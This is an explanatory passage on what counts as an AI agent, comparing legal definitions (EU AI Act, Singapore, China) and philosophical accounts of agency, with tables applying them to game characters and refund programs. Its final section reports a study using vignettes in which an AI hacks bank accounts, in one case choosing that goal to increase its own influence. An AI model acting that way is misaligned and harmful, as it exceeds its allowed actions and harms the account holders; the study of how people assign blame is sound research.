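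Most of this definition excludes very little. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treats adaptation as optional and allows people to deduce an implicit objective from a system's behaviour. Earlier attempts to measure goals showed that an observer can find some objective in almost anything. The definition therefore relies mainly on the word "infers" to exclude systems.

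*Recital 12*, an explanatory note published by the European Commission, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This rules out the state-machine guard, whose author wrote every rule. The recital accepts systems that infer by learning from data or by reasoning from knowledge that people have encoded. The Commission's guidelines list search methods under the second kind of inference. The planning guard searches through actions and effects that its developers encoded, so it seems to qualify.

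But the guidelines also have a section on systems outside the definition, and one of its examples is a chess program that uses minimax. This method works as follows:

1. List the legal moves.
2. For each move, list the opponent's possible replies.
3. Score each resulting position by a rule, such as counting 1 for a pawn and 9 for a queen.
4. Assume the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program.
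5. Make the move whose worst result is best.

Suppose the program can take a pawn with its queen. If the opponent misses the chance to capture the queen in return, the program is 1 point up, but if the opponent takes it, the program is 8 points down. Moving the queen to safety loses a pawn at worst, which leaves the program 1 point down. The program compares −8 with −1 and moves the queen to safety. Real programs make the same kind of comparison but look more moves ahead.

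The chess program considers options, predicts their results and picks the best one. It is one of the clearest examples of Salamon's algorithm and of what Drescher called a choice machine. The European Commission nevertheless put it among systems that can infer only narrowly and have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output. The program does not need to learn from data, and the Commission added that heuristic methods, practical shortcuts for finding a good enough answer, may lack adaptability.

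These reasons are hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines, where adapting after deployment is optional and searching through encoded knowledge counts as inference. The guidelines also give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI in one paragraph, but use "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" as a contrast in another.

The exclusion is also not firm. The Commission wrote only that systems outside the definition "may" include heuristics such as minimax, and that nobody can settle the matter from a list. A summary in the National Law Review goes further and treats programs based solely on minimax as excluded. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

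The mismatch arises because the legal definition depends mainly on how a system acquired its way of producing outputs, while Salamon considered what it does with its options. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained scores each move without a search program, but it easily fits the legal definition because it learned from data. Regulators have some reason to draw the line there, since people can usually check rules they wrote more easily than rules that came from training.

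Two guards that behave alike in every situation can still be classified differently. A developer might type one guard's table of states and rules, while a learning program derives an identical table for the other from recordings of play. Only the first guard follows rules that people alone defined. The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to how a system is built, so only the second guard could be an AI system.

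The Act's definition of an AI system matters little for a game. The Commission notes that the Act imposes no requirements on the vast majority of AI systems. The definition matters more for products near a prohibited or high-risk use. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) notes that breaking the prohibitions can cost a company up to 7% of its annual worldwide turnover.

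### Official definitions of agents in 2026

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) found no legal definition of "agent" in the Act or its accompanying draft technical standards. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms this. It finds broad agreement that, at a minimum, an agent processes input from its environment and takes actions that may affect that environment. That minimum alone would include the scripted guard, which detects a door and pushes it. The Commission adds that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose AI model, but it calls its views preliminary.

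The Commission considers the Act's existing definitions broad enough to cover agents. A company can't escape the Act by showing that its refund program is a workflow rather than an agent, because a workflow built on a language model is also an AI system. The difference may matter for the underlying model, because regulators can consider its autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate it as posing a systemic risk.

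Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI, which Raji and Bashir quote, states that there is no consensus on what an agent is, but that agents usually plan and act with some independence, over several steps, to achieve a goal the user has defined. In May, three Chinese authorities issued guidelines that define agents as intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The Chinese definition, as reported, does not mention a goal. How many simple programs it would include depends on how strictly officials interpret "autonomous".

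The table applies five of the definitions to the same systems. The entries are inferences from the definitions' wording, except for the chess program's doubtful status under the AI Act.

| Definition | State-machine guard | Planning guard | Minimax chess program | Refund workflow | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: the model directs its own steps | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Workflow | Agent |
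| Foster: generates courses of action without a complete model supplied in advance | No | No; its developers supplied the model | No; its programmer supplied the rules | No; code fixes the course | Yes, if it has lasting memory |
| The bank: forms a sequence of actions that changes other systems | No | Forms one, but affects only its own game | No; it affects only the board | Changes records, but in a fixed sequence | Yes |
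| Singapore: plans over several steps for a user's goal | No | Plans, but for a developer's goal | Plans, but for a goal its programmer built in | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act: is an AI system | No | Unclear | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |

### Cases on the border

Real products often combine these designs. In one pattern that Anthropic lists as a workflow, a central model divides a task into parts, gives them to other models and combines the results. Code fixes this arrangement, but the central model decides what the parts are. A coding product that works this way is therefore a workflow if classified by what fixed the overall pattern, though some people may call it an agent because a model formed the plan.

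In another of Anthropic's patterns, one model writes a draft and a second criticises it, in a loop. The steps never vary, but if the second model decides when the draft is good enough, it controls the number of rounds. The model that does the sorting in the refund workflow has even less control, because it picks one of three branches and code runs the rest, as with the routines in *No One Lives Forever 2*.

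The bank's requirement that an agent change other systems leads to further disagreements. A research assistant that plans its own searches but only reads web pages counts as an agent under Anthropic's definition but not the bank's. A conventional planner that schedules deliveries and places the orders might meet the bank's definition, but Foster would exclude it if engineers had specified all its actions and their effects.

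### What to record about a product

Anyone classifying a product can avoid some of these disputes by recording its features before choosing a label. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that a provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, not to classify its architecture. Foster adds the question of authority, because an agent that is able to delete a database may have no permission to do so for the task in hand. For the two refund programs, the record might look like this:

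| What to record | Refund workflow | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the order of steps | The programmer | The model, during each case |
| Who decides when to stop | The code, after the reply | The model, up to 20 rounds |
| Where the goal comes from | The rules for paying refunds | A written instruction to resolve the complaint |
| What it can change | Payments under €100 | Payments, orders and messages to any customer |
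| Who authorised this, and for what | The finance department, for recent orders | The finance department, for refunds only; nobody has approved exchanges |
| Data, connected systems and people affected | Order records, the payment system and the customer who wrote | The same, plus the courier and other customers |
| What it remembers between cases | Nothing | Notes on earlier complaints |

The person filling in such a record should ask for logs of actual runs, including some where a tool failed or a customer made an unusual request. A panel at the bank watched vendors demonstrate ten agent platforms and scored each platform on nine capabilities. Ali and colleagues found that the scores for eight of the nine correlated with the total at 0.93 or higher, although some of these capabilities, such as managing memory and supporting common technical standards, have little to do with each other.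 They concluded that the panel had partly rated the quality of the presentations.

The record also needs a date and the model's version. An assistant that plans its own searches to answer customers' questions becomes an agent under the bank's definition when the shop later gives it a tool for paying refunds, even if the model stays the same.

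## What difference is left: degree or kind

A developer could improve the planning guard until it considers many options, predicts the results of each and replans whenever something goes wrong. On one view, the guard would then differ from the human player only in how much of this it can do. Philosophers and biologists have proposed things it might still lack altogether, such as understanding, goals of its own, a life to preserve, or attitudes to its own desires.

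### From Goombas to planners

Brian Tomasik, in *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?*, argues that game characters differ from animals only in degree. He grades the characters by how useful it is to describe them as wanting something. The Goombas in *Super Mario Bros.* walk in one direction until they hit an obstacle and then turn round, so a player can predict them like a bouncing ball. The Hammer Bros. in the same game turn to face Mario and chase him if he waits long enough, so it helps to think of them as knowing where he is and wanting to hit him. The soldiers in *F.E.A.R.*, who plan their actions, rank higher.

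Tomasik sees no sharp line between mechanism and real goals. He writes that when someone chooses a college, inclinations towards different colleges compete in her brain and the strongest wins, which also looks mechanical from inside the brain. He suspects that brains impress people partly because nobody can follow all their workings. People tend to stop seeing a mind in a mechanism once they understand it.

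Tomasik takes the same view of sentience, the capacity to feel. Some characters have hit points, a number for how much more damage they can take, and act only to protect that number. He suggests that if human sentience is a boulder, a game character's might be a grain of sand. He gives less weight to a character's screams, because a developer can add a scream without any process behind it that resembles pain.

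The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo lists six abilities that make a system goal-directed and treats each as a matter of degree. The table applies his list to two of the pursuers at the office door.

| Ability | Planning guard | Human player |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness: knowing that it is part of the world and affects it | Stores facts about its own weapon and position | Knows she is playing a game and that others can see her |
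| Planning: considering many courses of action, including long ones | Searches, but mostly finds plans of one or two actions | Looks several moves ahead, and further outside the game |
| Consequentialism: choosing by the value of results | Chooses by listed effects and costs | Often, but also acts from habit or keeps a promise |
| Scale: caring about distant or long-term effects | Limited to the current level | Can plan for years ahead |
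| Coherence: working as a whole towards one plan | Has one active goal at a time | May want both to win and to go to bed |
| Flexibility: adapting plans as things change | Replans with a fixed list of actions | Can think of new actions |

The player is well ahead of the scripted character on most rows, but perhaps not on coherence, and people are far from fully consequentialist. A system can therefore be more agent-like than a person in one respect and much less so in another.

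Chai and Railton (2025) reach a similar view in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026. They describe an agent by its profile on seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A sponge larva ranks low on these capacities, but it can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to settle on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room also ranks low. They see little reason to deny that either is an agent, and they contrast both with a grain of sand that a current carries along a similar path.

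Tomasik's scale has no obvious lower limit. He accepts that we may predict the behavior of two electrons more easily by saying they want to avoid each other than by using the equations of physics. A critic can reply that if electrons want things, we no longer learn much about the guard by saying that it wants things too.

Small steps can also lead to a difference in kind, as when water warms one degree at a time until it turns to steam. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, argue for such a threshold between systems with some agent-like qualities and true agents. They point out that we rely on machines but do not trust them to care about our well-being, so the classification affects how much we should let a system do unsupervised.

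Researchers could test whether the remaining difference is only one of degree by building systems with more and more of each ability. The claim would gain support if behaviour improved gradually at every step, and lose support if some ability appeared only when developers added a particular ingredient, however far they had taken the others.

### Symbols without understanding

John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room where people pass him questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. By following an English rulebook for handling the symbols by their shapes, he produces answers so good that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, though he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer doesn't understand merely by running a program either, because it also only follows rules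 for handling symbols. Block's lookup table only retrieves stored answers, while Searle's rules could be used to compute them, but he thought this made no difference.

The planning guard seems to fit this description. Its symbol TargetIsDead means something to the developers who named it, but if they renamed it X17 throughout the code, the guard would behave the same way.

One reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Others replied that the symbols need a connection to the things they stand for, as they would have in a robot with a camera. Searle objected that signals from the camera would reach the man as more symbols. But no single neuron in a brain understands the signals it receives either. The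 guard's record of a blocked door also has such connections, since it changes when the player holds the door shut and affects where the guard goes next. Renaming the symbol doesn't change these connections.

Searle also distinguished intrinsic intentionality from "as-if" intentionality. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a thirsty person's desire is about water. We may say that a lawn is thirsty, but only as a figure of speech. Tomasik quotes Searle's comparison of the brain with the gut's network of nerves, which "perceives" and "decides" only in the as-if sense. Searle warned that anyone who denies this distinction must say that a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the earth. Tomasik accepts that conclusion and considers it one of his main points.

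Someone who rejects both positions still has a reason to distinguish the guard from the stone. Assuming that the planning guard has a goal helps us predict where it will go, whereas we can predict the stone's motion better with Newton's laws than by assuming it has a goal. We can make this distinction without deciding whether the guard's goal is intrinsic.

List (2024) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that describing a program's algorithm should not automatically make it wrong to credit the program with beliefs, just as describing a person's neurons does not make it wrong to say that she votes because of her beliefs. Whether a language model has beliefs is then largely an empirical question. List cites a study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found representations of places and dates inside language models that stayed stable when the wording of the prompt changed. A model that contradicted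 itself when questions were rephrased, and had no stable state behind its answers, would be a poor candidate for having beliefs.

Searle would not accept better answers as proof of understanding, because the answers in his thought experiment are already perfect. He thought understanding depends on causal powers that brains have and that other machines could have too. To test this, researchers would need a theory of what those powers are, and would then have to look for them in brains and computers.

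The more modest claim that a program understands doors in a practical sense is easier to test. A person who understands doors can take one off its hinges and use it as a shield or a ramp. The planning guard cannot, because its developers listed no such action. A language model can describe these uses, and an experimenter could put the model in a game where one of them is the only way forward. Success would be evidence of practical understanding, even if Searle called it "as-if" understanding.

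### Where the goals came from

A developer gave the planning guard its goals. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, a philosophy course page, argues that this matters, using the example of Ted, a paranoid survivalist who builds an armed robot to guard his home. The robot treats a visitor as a friend if it has seen Ted open the door and talk to that person normally. One day the regular postman is ill, and the robot kills his substitute. People would scrap the robot to prevent more deaths, but they would send Ted to a secure psychiatric hospital.

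The argument is that a true agent needs original agency, while anything that someone designs and programs has only derived agency. Training does not change this, because a trained machine derives its agency from whoever set the rewards. Surprising behaviour does not change it either, because the designer should get the credit for it.

By this reasoning, a child whose parents reward and punish her might also have only derived agency. A defender could reply that her parents did not design her, and that evolution, which gave her hunger and fear, is not an agent whose plans she carries out. But this makes the difference depend on who made a system. If an accident assembled an exact copy of Ted's robot, the copy would have no designer, but it is hard to believe that this would make it an agent when the original was not.

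The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a better reason to care about origins. In *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999), he compared a thermostat with a bird. A metal strip in the thermostat bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. The bend indicates the temperature, but it controls the heating only because an engineer knew this and connected the two. The bird eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and vomits. Afterwards it avoids anything that looks like a monarch, including the viceroy, a butterfly that is good to eat. Something in the bird that indicates this appearance now controls what it does because of the bird's own experience. Dretske concluded that the bird acts for a reason of its own, even though it is mistaken about the viceroy.

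On Dretske's account, the planning guard is like the thermostat, because a developer specified what kicking does to a door. A program that learned by trial and error might be like the bird. His distinction may therefore separate some programs from others, rather than programs from people. It also groups a person's inborn reflexes with the thermostat, since evolution set them up before the person was born.

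Experimenters can test whether learning explains a program's behaviour in the way Dretske describes. They could take a program trained in a world where blue objects cause harm and red ones do not, and retrain it from scratch with the colours swapped. If a different internal signal then controls what the program avoids, what that signal indicates helps to explain why it has that role. This test does not apply to the guard, because the guard did not learn its behaviour.

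Learning during training may still not be enough. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require an agent's actions to depend on what it has experienced and learned as an individual. A cat can develop a liking for pushing mugs off tables, whereas a Mars rover explores because people built it to do so. They judged that the language models of 2024 did not yet meet this standard. But they thought the memory system Park and colleagues gave their simulated townspeople, combined with other modules, might make an artificial agent possible. A tester could give two copies of the same model different experiences over several weeks and check whether their goals begin to differ, not just their answers about the past.

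The usual objection to all these arguments is that people did not choose their first goals either. The player did not choose to be hungry or to enjoy winning. List notes that courts hold people responsible without asking whether they controlled everything that formed their character, since nobody could meet that condition. Chai and Railton add that people still specify most of an AI system's end goals, but that this is a fact about current systems, not a feature of agency. People and other animals can change their end goals as well as how they pursue them.

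This suggests looking for a narrower difference, namely whether a system ever replaces an end goal by itself. A random fault would not count. The new goal should guide later actions over a long period, and it should not be predictable from the system's instructions or training. Anyone who traces every such change in a machine back to its training should apply the same standard to a person's upbringing.

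### Something to lose

A bacterium swims towards sugar, which it uses to rebuild its own parts, and it falls apart without food. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde base their definition of agency on this kind of self-maintenance. On their account, an agent marks itself off from its surroundings, is a source of activity, and regulates that activity by norms that follow from what it needs to keep existing. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell argues in *Free Agents* (2023) that purpose began with living things because they have to keep acting to stay alive, so events can be good or bad for them.

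Nothing is good or bad for the planning guard in this way. When the guard dies, the program keeps running and can create another. The developer could also reverse how the guard treats hit points so that it ran towards bullets, and the program would work as well as before. A bacterium altered to swim away from food would soon die.

In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can fully capture how an organism finds out which of the countless features of its surroundings matter to it. An algorithm works on a task that someone has already defined precisely. The *F.E.A.R.* planner is an example, because its developers decided in advance which facts it could use, which nobody did for the player.

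But people do many things that have little to do with staying alive, and a hunger striker acts against her own survival. A defender can say that the striker uses abilities that evolved to keep her ancestors alive. That explains where the abilities came from, but a machine might acquire similar ones in another way. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil left life and consciousness out of their conditions because they did not want to exclude artificial agents before examining any.

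Requiring self-maintenance may not exclude all machines either. A robot that gathered its own energy and rebuilt its own parts might satisfy the definition in *Defining Agency*. Researchers could compare it with a robot that ran the same learning program but relied on engineers for maintenance. If only the self-maintaining robot learned to protect itself in ways nobody had rewarded, or to notice new dangers nobody had labeled, that would support the biologists. If both robots did equally well, self-maintenance would look less important.

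Putting a program in surroundings that nobody has described for it tests the claim about relevance. SIMA 2 completed some tasks in games it was not trained on, so it did not need a developer to list what mattered in each game. But it was built on a language model trained on text by people, who had already picked out much of what matters. A stronger test would use a world with unfamiliar rules and objects and give the program no instructions beyond a way to keep going.

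### Wanting to want something else

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other agents in their attitudes to their own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he described two drug addicts. One hates his addiction and wants his desire for the drug to stop moving him to act. The other has no view about which of his desires should move him to act. Frankfurt called the second a wanton, and he thought that very young children and all nonhuman animals are also wantons.

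The planning guard would be at best what Frankfurt calls a wanton, because its program ranks its goals but represents no preference about which goals to have. The player can be annoyed at how much she wants to win, though she may not be able to do much about it, like the people in the diary study whose habits went against their intentions. Frankfurt's unwilling addict also fails to stop, but he is a person in Frankfurt's sense because he wants his desire to stop to prevail over his desire for the drug.

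A developer could add a routine that lowers the priority of attacking if the guard keeps dying. The routine would adjust one goal, but only to serve another. Frankfurt's defender can say that a person does more when she asks which desires are worth acting on. The philosopher Gary Watson questioned why a desire about a desire should have special authority, since it is only one more desire. If its authority depends on a further desire, that desire needs support too, and so on without end. If it doesn't, Frankfurt needs to explain why the guard's extra routine lacks the same authority.

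Evidence from language models is harder to interpret, since they can produce fluent regret about their own habits because people have written a great deal of it. An experimenter would learn more by letting an agent change its own settings and observing whether it makes the same change under differently worded prompts, gives something up to keep the change, and later behaves accordingly. Failure on all three would suggest that its statements about its desires were only text. Success would be evidence of something like Frankfurt's second level, though training might simply have rewarded consistency.

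### Who gets the blame

We blame people for what they do, perhaps partly because they can reflect on their desires. The philosopher Susan Wolf, whose argument the course page discusses, contrasted "reactive" attitudes such as gratitude and resentment with the objective attitude of a mechanic towards a car. She imagined an android whose programmer controls it from moment to moment, and thought that only the objective attitude would fit it. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* replies that such an android is a remote-controlled vehicle, so resenting it makes sense as a way of resenting its operator. The human player's character in the corridor is the same kind of case, but the planning guard has no operator.

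A program could meet List's conditions for free will. He counts a system as having free will if we have good explanatory reasons to see it as an agent with goals, with alternatives to choose from, and with control over what it does. Control requires that its intentions make the difference to its actions, so it would not act without the intention, and with the intention it would also act in similar circumstances. A tester could check this in the planning guard by deleting its goal of killing the enemy and then restoring it in several levels. The guard might well pass, but few people would resent it for winning, which suggests that free will in List's practical sense is not enough for blame.

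Chai and Railton argue that something can be held accountable without having a unified self. In their view, chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and emotion, but so do corporations, which courts can fine or break up. They consider an accident in which a self-driving car has passed every safety test and neither its maker nor the person in it was careless. Limiting what the car's program may do could then serve as a penalty from which it learns. This can be tested, since the program would have to behave differently because of the penalty, without engineers rewriting it. It would also have to remain the same program long enough for this to happen, and companies continually update and replace their programs.

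How people actually assign responsibility is a separate question. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave each participant, in the United Kingdom or the United States, one of three short stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In the first, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking. In the second, the user asks only for money, and the AI picks the method. In the third, the AI also sets the goal, having inferred that money would increase its influence. Participants then rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100.

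| Who chose what | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chose goal, AI chose means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose goal and means | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

People's ratings of how far the AI was the cause changed when it chose the means, but did not change significantly when it also chose the goal. If the origin of goals were the important boundary in ordinary judgements, letting the AI choose the goal should have made a clear difference. In these stories, people seem to have cared more about who decided to commit the crime.

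Participants did not treat the AI quite like a person, though. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking, a human who hacked on explicit orders received a blame rating of about 87, against 47 for an AI that did the same. The researchers suggest that people think a human is freer to refuse. This could be a difference of degree, in how much freedom people assume each has, or a rule that they apply only to humans. An experimenter could test this by describing an AI that had often refused such orders before. If participants then blamed it as much as a human, that would support the degree explanation.

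The ratings also depended on who else appeared in the story. When the researchers mentioned the AI's developer, participants rated the user as less of a cause, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. When the researchers described the AI as a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out, the rating of a user who had asked only for money fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done nothing different. Participants were also rating an AI in fictional cases, which is different from resenting it or wanting to punish it. Their answers are evidence of how a jury might see an AI system, but they cannot show whether the system deserves blame.
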